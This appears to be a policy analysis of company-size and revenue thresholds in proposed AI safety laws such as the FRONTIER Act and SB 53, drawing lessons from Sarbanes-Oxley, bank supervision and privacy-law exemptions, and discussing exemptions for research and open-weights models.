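| Anthropic's framework | Above | Above if at least five-sixths of its revenue comes from AI |
| The same framework with "or" changed to "and" | Below | Below |
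| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Above | Below |

Joining the conditions with "and" exempts any company that fails either one. The software company is a fairly good candidate for exemption, because its research budget is small by frontier standards. But the "and" also exempts the lab, which spends twelve times as much on AI.

Changing "and" to "or" in the FRONTIER Act would exempt too few developers. Any developer that had trained a frontier model and earned $17 million a year would enter the large tier, however little it spent. An "or" works in Anthropic's framework because both of its thresholds are high.

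A better repair is to delete the revenue condition from the large tier. Every company this would add to the tier has trained a frontier model and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so it can afford an audit. The condition may be left over from the June draft, which exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Safe Superintelligence is a real example of a company like the research lab. Founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, it raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product.

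### Duties below the tiers

Rules differ in what they require of a company that fails an entity test. Under Anthropic's framework, a company below both dollar figures has no duties, but SB 53 still requires a smaller frontier developer to publish basic facts about the models it releases and to report serious incidents.

The FRONTIER Act takes California's approach. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and forbids it from knowingly misleading readers in that report. The developer must tell the under secretary within 72 hours if it has reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. If the incident threatens someone's life, the developer must inform a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Secretary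 of Commerce may also issue an emergency order against a developer of any size.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, undergo a yearly outside audit, register, and provide a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports on their safeguards at least every six months.

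The duties of a developer below the tiers look modest, but a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, whatever the developer's size. A company with twenty employees could owe as much as $30 million for publishing a report a month late. Anthropic suggests penalties that grow with worldwide revenue, which would suit a law with tiers better.

The bottom tier also has a large gap. A developer's public report must describe the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller developer could truthfully report that it had assessed nothing. The report is due only when the developer makes a model available to others. If the research lab uses its model only internally, it need not publish a report or even register. The Commerce Department might first hear of the model when the lab reports an incident. The July break-in at Hugging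 Face also involved an unreleased model.

The gap matters less for the opposite error. As computing gets cheaper, the bottom tier will fill with companies that could train a 10^26 model for a few million dollars. The entity tests will exempt them from audits, but not from incident reports or fines. Only a higher compute threshold, or a dollar condition on the bottom tier too, would exempt them from the law entirely.

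### Cliffs, grace periods and takeovers

Any dollar threshold creates a cliff, where one more dollar brings a set of new duties. Suppose the large tier's duties cost $3 million a year. A company that has just reached $1 billion of AI spending over three years has averaged about $333 million a year, so compliance adds less than 1% to its AI budget. The first tier's cliff can be steeper, because a start-up with $2 million in revenue may have to hire its first compliance lawyer when it crosses the compute threshold.

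A cliff can also change how a company behaves. The research lab might delay signing a $15 million contract because it would raise the lab's revenue from $40 million to $55 million and move it into the large tier. Dividing the duties into tiers makes each cliff smaller but creates more of them.

Grace periods give a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that enters the large tier must publish its framework, hire an auditor and register within 90 days or by a year after the law's enactment, whichever is later. The grace period starts when a developer "first qualifies". The bill recalculates each company's totals every month, so a company near a threshold could leave the tier and return two years later. On a literal reading, it would get no second grace period. A drafter could give a new 90 days to any company that returns after more than a year.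 The drafter could also keep a company in its tier for a full year after it drops below the thresholds, so that its duties don't change from month to month.

A takeover can immediately move a developer into a higher tier, because the bill adds its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own. Suppose a retailer with annual revenue of $50 billion and annual AI spending of $200 million buys the software company on March 15. On April 1 their combined AI spending over three years is $900 million, so the software company stays below the large tier. If the retailer buys the research lab instead, the lab immediately meets the revenue condition and has until June 30 to comply with the large tier's duties. Either company would enter the very large tier if its buyer were a technology group that had spent $30 billion on AI over three years.

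The bill apparently counts the buyer's money for the whole 36 months, including the years before it owned the developer. This makes sense if the test measures whether a company can pay for compliance, but less sense if it measures danger, because the acquisition doesn't change the developer's model.

The reverse transaction is more worrying. A technology group could spin off its AI lab as an independent company with $10 billion in cash and no customers. Once the parent gave up control, its revenue would no longer count, and the lab could fall out of both upper tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies could not easily hide behind such arrangements, because courts and regulators can already look through sham corporate structures, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. But a spin-off can be genuine. If there were no revenue condition, the lab's own spending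 would keep it in the large tier.

### Which amounts rise with inflation

Anthropic's framework adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation but has no such provision for its $1 billion spending threshold. After ten years of 3% inflation, the revenue threshold would rise to about $672 million, while the spending threshold would stay at $1 billion, worth about $744 million in today's money. The FRONTIER Act doesn't raise any of its amounts automatically, but the under secretary may raise all of them. California's $500 million threshold is also fixed unless the legislature changes it.

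Indexing the spending threshold to inflation prevents only slow drift. If AI budgets grow much faster than prices, many more companies will still exceed it. A company that spends $300 million on AI this year and increases its budget by half each year will pass $1 billion in three years. If the leaders' budgets have grown as fast, it will be no closer to the frontier. To make the threshold follow the frontier, a drafter could tie it to the leaders' spending instead, for example at a twentieth of the average reported by the five biggest spenders.

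### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would go further and let the entity test decide whether the law applies at all. They argue that a company's characteristics are a better trigger than a model's.

They argue, in part, that training compute no longer identifies the riskiest models. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer could also run dozens of small models together, none of which would meet the threshold. Training compute will also become harder to count. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator would have to decide how much of the compute it uses each day counts as training.

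Their other argument is that some dangers come from the company and not from any one model, which is true however well anyone counts. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that could stop a release. They compare AI companies to banks. A bank's failures can make a safe account risky overnight, which is one reason regulators supervise the bank as a whole. The law can approve medicines product by product because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does.

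Supervising the company would also make some duties easier to write. A rule that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models. A covered company could instead report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

They reject a trigger based on dangerous abilities because a developer could escape the law by not looking for them. A spending test avoids that incentive. They also expect it to need fewer updates, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. They are probably right about the list, but spending figures can go out of date quickly, as the growing budgets above show. Their clause is also weak because it counts only research aimed at abilities comparable to or beyond ordinary human thinking, and a company could deny having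 that aim.

The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with a financial test, which applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. But it keeps the weakness they find in compute triggers, because a company that spent $5 billion a year on many smaller models would have no duties under the bill.

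### The small developer with a dangerous model

Exempting small developers assumes that they are less dangerous. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED's reporter replied that a few promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Both remarks concern whether the test spares start-ups, but for safety it matters more whether a start-up could train a dangerous model without meeting the threshold, as a lab with $3.6 billion of investors' money plainly could.

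The assumption was safer when progress came mainly from ever larger training runs. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could then identify the companies making advances by tracking their resources, and place the burden on those best able to bear it. He saw increasing evidence that this period was ending. If a new method let a company with thirty employees match the leaders for $50 million, the company would be exempt under every spending test in the table.

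Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating only the biggest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. Even then, they would keep the entity test, because the most advanced models would still present new risks, and they would add heavy public investment in defences. They admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. Restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between countries.

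These tests can also miss state-backed developers. Suppose a foreign government funds a research institute in California with $500 million a year and the institute sells nothing. The institute falls below the state revenue test and both of Anthropic's figures. Its $1.5 billion of spending over three years meets the FRONTIER Act's spending condition for the large tier, but it fails the revenue condition. If the government lent the institute a supercomputer instead of giving it money, even its spending might look small, because the bill counts only "amounts paid or incurred". No entity test in an American law would help with a foreign institute that did no business in the United States.

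A spending test with no revenue condition can cover the California institute without adding any small companies, provided it values donated computing at its market price. No dollar threshold will work for a cheap but dangerous model, so the law would also need a clause letting the regulator move a named developer into a higher tier when tests show that its model presents the catastrophic risk the law was written for. The developer would have a right of appeal. The regulator would need test results to use this clause, so even the smallest frontier developers would have to run some basic tests.

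## How small-entity exemptions fared in financial and data-protection law

The revenue and spending tests in AI laws are too new to have a track record; California's has applied for less than a year. But securities, banking and privacy laws have exempted smaller organisations for much longer. For each exemption in the table, a drafter would want to know whether it survived, whether it relieved the firms it covered, and whether firms changed their behaviour to stay under the threshold.

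| What smaller organisations avoid | Original line | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of internal controls (US listed companies) | $75 million of shares held by outsiders (2003) | Permanent in 2010; wider in 2012 and 2020; $2 billion line proposed in May 2026 |
| Stricter supervision of US banks | $50 billion in assets (2010) | $250 billion in 2018 |
| Records of data processing (EU) | 250 staff (2018) | 750 staff proposed in May 2025 |
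| California's consumer privacy law | $25 million in revenue (2018) | $26.625 million in 2025, through indexing |
| Australia's Privacy Act | A$3 million in turnover (2001) | None |

### The Sarbanes-Oxley auditor rule

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to those controls. Congress meant both requirements to apply to listed companies of every size, but the SEC postponed them for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or large shareholders.

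The first postponement gave small companies until April 2005. The SEC then extended the deadline repeatedly until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's attestation. Two years later, Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC widened the exemption further to include companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a float below $700 million.

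The exemption also saved small companies money. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces GAO figures on audit fees in 2004. Among companies worth up to $75 million, the median fee was 1.14% of revenue for those that filed a report on their controls and 0.79% for those that didn't. Among companies worth more than $1 billion that filed a report, it was 0.13%. If the two groups of small companies were otherwise alike, the exemption saved a company with $30 million in revenue about $100,000 a year.

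In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used the $75 million line as a natural experiment, comparing companies just above it, which had to comply in 2004, with companies just below it, which could wait. Some companies had probably reduced their float to avoid complying, which would bias the comparison. Iliev therefore used each company's float in 2002, before anyone had a reason to manipulate it, to predict which side of the line it would fall on. Compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. It also imposed costs, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies.

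A fall in market value measures shareholders' own estimate of their loss, not what an exemption costs when an auditor would have found a problem. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimate that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They estimate the costs at $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that misreported their controls and didn't fix them, and a delayed $935 million fall in market value. The costs are harder to measure than the savings because estimating them requires identifying companies that hid bad controls. If these estimates are even roughly right, the exemption cost investors in the exempt companies more than it saved in audit fees.

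### Staying under $75 million

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately stayed small. The estimates here come from a 2008 draft, which used 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth up to $150 million. Companies already above the exemption threshold made a useful comparison group because, until December 2005, they could become exempt only if their revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The study measured the gap in behaviour between exempt and covered companies from mid-2003 to 2005, then subtracted the gap between similar groups in 1999–2001, before the law existed.

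On this measure, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under $75 million a year later. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which had the most to lose from growing, cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They also paid out more cash and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

Some companies also seem to have timed bad news to lower their float on the date it was measured. The SEC measured float only on the last day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, the share of bad news in exempt companies' announcements was 29 percentage points higher than predicted from the comparison. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate is based on only 175 observations. Gao and colleagues also could not tell whether managers avoided the audit to save shareholders money or to protect perks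 that better controls would have exposed.

Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching", and they can use it to estimate what a rule costs. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) examines thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of public float. A company slightly over a threshold can get back under it by replacing some of its shares with debt, but this leaves it with more debt than it would otherwise choose. The further over the threshold the company is, the more the extra debt costs it. At some distance above the threshold, getting back under costs a company exactly as much as complying. Economists can estimate the cost of the rule by finding the company at that point and estimating what the extra debt would cost it.

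By this method, each set of rules cost 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. Together, the rules cost the median American listed company 4.3%. These figures are net of the company's own benefits, such as cheaper borrowing, and exclude any benefit to the public.

An earlier version of the study, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), found that companies near the thresholds mostly replaced shares with debt rather than changing their operations. If so, the thresholds distorted balance sheets but had little effect on growth. Another study, which used a different comparison, found that companies cut investment, so the harm to growth remains in dispute.

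Companies may also have cared less about the $75 million threshold than either study suggests. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected companies' public floats from their filings for 1993 to 2015. For the years after Sarbanes-Oxley, he found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came from 2003 to 2009. Bunching below the threshold almost disappeared from 2010 to 2015, although the exemption was by then permanent and therefore more valuable to companies that qualified.

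He acknowledges that weak bunching could mean either that compliance was cheap or that avoidance was expensive. The timing favours the first explanation. Early compliers faced a shortage of auditors who knew the new rule, and in 2007 regulators replaced the first auditing standard with a less demanding one. Ewens and colleagues based their estimate for the $75 million threshold on 2003 to 2007, when avoidance was strongest, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Companies seem to try hardest to avoid a duty when it is new and its cost is unknown, which for an AI law would be the years just after it took effect.

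### The proposal to exempt four companies in five

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, only companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have reported to the SEC for five years would still need the auditor's attestation. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* reports that the SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027.

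The SEC argues that heavier reporting has contributed to a fall in the number of American companies that report to it, from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024 (Mondaq, *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*). The bunching research gives this argument little support. Ewens and colleagues calculated in 2021 that removing every cost they had measured would reverse only 7.4% of the decline since 2000 in private companies' likelihood of going public.

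George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected to the proposal in a letter to the SEC. Georgiev (2026) points out that Congress designed the relief for newly listed companies as a temporary transition with set end points, and that the proposal would make light duties the permanent default. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority to exempt most public companies from rules written for public companies.

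Two details of the SEC's proposal are worth copying even if the rest is not adopted. The SEC would average the share price over ten trading days, which would reduce the effect of a single well-timed piece of bad news. A company would change category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold, so a brief rise in its share price would not bring new duties. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, changes a developer's tier after one month above its threshold.

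Widening the definition of a small entity can also affect rulemaking without exempting anyone directly. American agencies must consider the burden on small entities when they write rules. In November 2026 the SEC raised the ceiling for a "small" investment adviser from $25 million in managed assets to $1 billion. This increased the share of registered advisers that count as small from about 3% to roughly two-thirds, according to *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs* (Almazora, 2026). The advisers' duties stayed the same, but the SEC must now consider the burden on most of the industry as small entities whenever it writes a new rule.

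### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including stress tests that estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Regional banks complained that the $50 billion threshold grouped them with Wall Street. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that his bank posed no risk to the financial system.

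At least one bank visibly managed its size to stay under the $50 billion line. New York Community Bancorp ended 2016 with $48.9 billion in assets and 2017 with $49.1 billion. It passed $50 billion in 2018, the year Congress raised the line to $250 billion.

The new law left the Federal Reserve free to apply stricter standards to any bank with more than $100 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed set fairly light standards for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB, which had passed the old threshold in 2017, then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited their investors' money. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next day, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more.

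Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He first blamed SVB's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks. He then blamed the Fed's own supervisors for being slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

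Barr also blamed the changes of 2018 and 2019. He estimated that SVB would have held about 9% less cash and easily sold assets than the earlier rules required in December 2022, and 17% less in February 2023. Its first stress test by the Fed was not due until 2024. He said the drive to reduce burdens had also made supervisors less assertive, because they felt they needed more evidence before acting.

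There are good reasons to think other faults mattered more. A bank can meet a liquidity rule that assumes a month of heavy withdrawals and still fail if customers try to take out most of its deposits in two days. The Fed's stress tests for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall, so they would not have tested for the danger that ruined SVB. In its review, GAO also treated slow supervision and the bank's risky strategy as central causes. Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had weakened supervision. Barr was not a neutral judge of them either, because he had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act at the Treasury.

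The old rules might well not have saved SVB. But under them, a 9% shortfall in December would have been a breach supervisors could act on three months before the run, and stricter supervision would have begun years earlier, when the bank was a quarter of its final size. The higher threshold removed some chances to notice the problem, although supervisors had already missed or mishandled others.

### Privacy thresholds in Europe, California and Australia

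Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep a written record of what personal data they process and why. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees. But the exemption doesn't cover processing that is likely to put people's rights at risk, is "not occasional", or involves sensitive data such as health information or criminal convictions.

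European data protection authorities confirmed in 2018 that any one of these conditions is enough to restore the record-keeping duty, though only for the processing concerned. A bakery with six employees, for example, has to record its payroll because paying staff every month is not occasional, and its file of sick notes because they contain health data. Those two records cover most of the personal data it has. The exemption has remained in force since 2018 but relieves almost no firms of the duty, so it gives them no reason to stay below 250 staff.

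In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit for the GDPR's record-keeping exemption from 250 to 750 employees and requiring organisations below it to record only processing likely to create a high risk. The new condition matters much more than the new number. If the Commission had tripled the limit but kept the words "not occasional", a firm with 600 employees that regularly processed personal data would still have had to keep records. The change has a drawback, because organisations often discover that they are doing something risky when they write the record.

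California's consumer privacy law covers a business that meets any one of three tests. Only the revenue threshold, originally $25 million a year, is indexed to inflation. By January 2025 it had risen only 6.5%, to $26.625 million, while American consumer prices had risen about 25% since the law passed. An indexing clause should therefore name its base year and the date of the first adjustment.

The revenue threshold also protected fewer small businesses than it seemed to. As first written, the law covered any business, regardless of revenue, that bought, sold, received or shared for commercial purposes the personal information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year. A website that collected data from 137 new devices a day could reach that number with hardly any revenue. In 2020 voters approved a change that dropped devices from the count and raised the minimum to 100,000 consumers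 or households.

Since 2001, Australia's Privacy Act has exempted most businesses with turnover of A$3 million or less. The threshold has not been adjusted for inflation, which would have raised it to about A$5.5 million by 2025, so the exemption has slowly narrowed. It still covers more than nine in ten Australian businesses. Health services and businesses that trade in personal information are not exempt, but a start-up with four employees and no revenue could hold intimate details about a million users of its app and remain exempt.

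In 2008, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended abolishing the small-business exemption from the Privacy Act. The government agreed in principle in 2023, subject to consultation on the effects on small business, but the first round of amendments, passed in late 2024, left the exemption in place. Abolition would impose privacy duties on more than two million businesses at once, and many owners would object.

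### What carries over to a few dozen developers

Audit costs are likely to fall on AI developers much as they fell on listed companies. Much of the work in an audit doesn't depend on the client's size, so if the law requires the same audit of everyone, the audit will take a larger share of a small developer's budget. This supports lighter duties for small developers, but not a full exemption.

The usual defence of size exemptions in securities law works less well for AI. The SEC can say that the companies it would still cover account for about 93.5% of public float, so most of investors' money would stay under the full rules. A company's size roughly limits how much its shareholders can lose, but a developer's revenue doesn't limit how much harm its AI model can do. A law that covers the developers earning 93.5% of the industry's revenue might miss a lab that has no customers but has one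 of the most dangerous models.

Avoidance would also be harder to detect statistically among a small number of AI developers. Researchers needed thousands of observations to detect bunching of 13%. If ten developers were near a revenue threshold, the same tendency would move one or two of them, and no statistical test could distinguish that from chance. With so few companies, however, a regulator could ask each one near the threshold why it had postponed a contract or moved its research into a new company.

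How companies stay below a threshold also matters. A listed company that cuts investment to avoid an audit does the public no good. Neither does an AI developer that turns away customers to keep its revenue down, because its model remains just as dangerous. But staying below a compute threshold usually means training a weaker model. Imposing obligations abruptly at a revenue threshold is therefore harder to justify than doing so at a compute threshold.

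Lobbying could easily widen an AI exemption, as it did in banking. A company just above a threshold, or about to cross it, gains the most from raising it, and in a field this small it can take its case directly to the legislators who write the bill. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the banking threshold two years before his bank crossed it. Such a request may be reasonable, but a company's own account of its risks is not enough reason to grant it. Before any increase, a statute could require the regulator to name each developer that would leave the more heavily regulated tier and publish the latest test results for its models. This would be impractical for thousands of companies, but it might apply to only five AI developers.

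An AI law could easily repeat the GDPR's mistake. If it exempted small developers "unless they regularly train or modify models", the exemption would cover almost no one, because nearly every AI developer does that. An exemption that lapsed whenever a model "may pose a risk" would have the same flaw. Drafters can check for this by applying every condition to ten real companies that the exemption is meant to help.

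SVB also shows the risk of relying on officials to cover a dangerous company below the threshold. A clause that lets a regulator move a named developer into a higher tier resembles the power Congress left to the Fed for banks above $100 billion. The Fed had that power while SVB's assets tripled but did not use it to put the bank under the old standards. A few dozen developers are easier to watch than the American banking system, but an AI company can grow faster than a bank. The clause would be more reliable if certain events, such as a tripling of AI spending within two years or a failed safety test, required the regulator to decide within 60 days whether to move the developer up, and to publish its reasons.

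## Exempting open-source models and scientific research

Drafters often want to exempt scientists and developers who publish their models, regardless of their revenue or spending. Who is covered depends on what the law exempts. It can exempt a kind of user, such as universities; a purpose, such as scientific research; a stage, meaning work before release; or a form of release, usually open weights, where the developer lets anyone download the model's parameters.

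| Developer | Universities exempt | Research purpose exempt | Work before release exempt | Open weights exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab that studies its own model and shares it with nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company research team doing the same study | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company testing a product before launch | No | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up that has published its weights for any use | No | No | No | Yes |
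| University lab that has published its weights | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |

A regulator can check in a minute whether a developer is an accredited university, but may need months to establish a project's purpose. Exempting work done before a model's release is the riskiest choice for a safety law. The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so a law with that exemption would not have applied.

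### Research under the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development, including commercial work, before the system or model goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions.

Wernick and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that scientists may lose both research exclusions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act by publishing a model. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of general-purpose models contains a separate research exclusion, which also ends at that point. A model can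 be placed on the market free of charge, so uploading one alongside a conference paper, as major AI conferences encourage, might be enough to lose the exclusions.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, since they list uploading a model to a public repository for download as an example of placing it on the market. The best reply is that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and EU product guidance doesn't treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding prefer a broader meaning of "commercial", because the Act also places duties on public bodies. A single upload by a university department still seems defensible as non-commercial, but a lab that releases a new model every few months with an industrial partner would have a weaker case.

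Scientists could try to stay within the research exclusion by publishing under a research-only licence. But such a licence isn't open source under the Commission's guidelines, so if the exclusion turned out not to apply, they wouldn't get the relief for open models either. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, but they expect university lawyers to advise against publishing while the law is unclear.

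The research exclusion may also be too generous to companies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that Article 2(6) doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could label product development as science, and the same team sometimes does both. Companies already use some research-only datasets commercially, a practice known as data laundering, and they could do the same with models. Some scholars would therefore reserve the exclusion for researchers who make their results public. If "results" included the model itself, scientists would have to publish their models to qualify, but on Wernick and Meding's reading, publishing a model would end the exclusion.

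The exclusion for work before release does not cover every unreleased model. Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission also expected developers who were training models with systemic risk for the EU market in August 2025 to notify it within two weeks, without waiting for release.

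### What counts as open source in Europe

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Another article exempts open-model providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Providers of open models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because a model's weights reveal little about that data. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

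A model qualifies only if its developer lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. It does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The developer may add proportionate safety restrictions, for example on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

The European Commission lets developers of open-source models keep their exemption if they earn money from optional support or a premium version, but not if they earn it from access to the model. They lose the exemption if they make users buy a support contract, or if they offer the model only on their own website and show paid advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data solely to keep the model secure and makes no money from it.

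Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fails both the licence test and the compute test. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the database *Compute-intensive models* puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's R1 probably passes both tests, since its licence is permissive and its underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

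A law that doesn't define "open source" leaves all these details open to dispute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill separate from the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to disclose information about their training data and test results. It exempts any "fully open-source model" but doesn't define the phrase. One of its triggers is more than 10 million downloads a month, and most models that reach that number have open weights. Depending on what "fully" means, the bill could cover the most popular of these models or almost none of them.

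### Universities in American law

New York's amended RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Exceptions*. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions.

The original bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), exempted accredited universities regardless of location. The new wording limits the exemption to universities in New York. This affects universities elsewhere because the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If Cornell and Stanford each released a model trained with 10^26 operations to New Yorkers, only Cornell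 could claim the exemption. State universities may not need it, since the New York State Senate's *Definitions* describe the organisations the law covers as nongovernmental.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, MultiState reports. Stanford earns far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a university that trained such a model would fall into the bottom tier unless it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Illinois's SB 315 also starts at 10^26 operations, a threshold that alone excludes any university that can't afford such a training run.

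New York's exceptions don't mention open models. The June discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, treated open release as a possible source of risk. It listed releasing a model's weights among the changes that could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Who is near the thresholds

Few universities can train a model large enough to need an exemption. The table uses the chip speed from the first section, 30% of 990 trillion operations per second, and assumes one project uses the whole machine.

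| Machine | AI chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University's cluster (2024) | 300 | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (2025) | 5,448 | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany (2025) | About 24,000 | 16 days | 5 months |

Many research groups share the two national machines, so no single group is likely to get all of JUPITER for five months. The European threshold is within reach, though. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63% of the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one. A successor with 120 billion parameters and the same training data would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 and lose the relief for open models.

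A university exemption from a 10^26 rule therefore has very little effect today, but its effect will grow each year if the threshold stays fixed. At the falling prices assumed earlier, a large research grant could pay for a 10^26 run by 2034. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training runs, most universities would never need the exemption.

Open models are closer to the thresholds. In an early count of models above 10^23 operations, Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found that almost half had downloadable weights, but most of those had used less than 10^24. A later Epoch AI list had 33 models at or above 10^25, including Llama 3.1 405B. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 without its weights. It is less clear whether an open model has passed 10^26 since then. For example, Epoch AI lists GLM-5.2, which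 the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026 with unrestricted weights, but gives no figure for its training compute.

### The dispute over open weights

Open models are much closer to the frontier in capability than their training compute suggests. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. The gap on its capability index was about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag may have changed since, and a general index doesn't measure whether a model can help make a weapon.

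Some of the strongest open models of 2025 were also far below either threshold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text with 32 billion parameters active for each token, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A compute rule already leaves out models like this one and R1, even without an open-source exemption. Adding one would mainly exempt the largest open models.

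Supporters of an exemption also want outsiders to be able to examine those models. With the weights, a university team can study a model's internal workings, retrain part of it, and repeat the experiment on exactly the same model two years later. A company may withdraw a model that it offers only as a closed service. Open weights also let a small firm build a product without depending on a rival's prices, and let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to another company. These benefits are good reasons not to discourage publication, but weaker reasons to excuse a developer from testing a model before publishing it.

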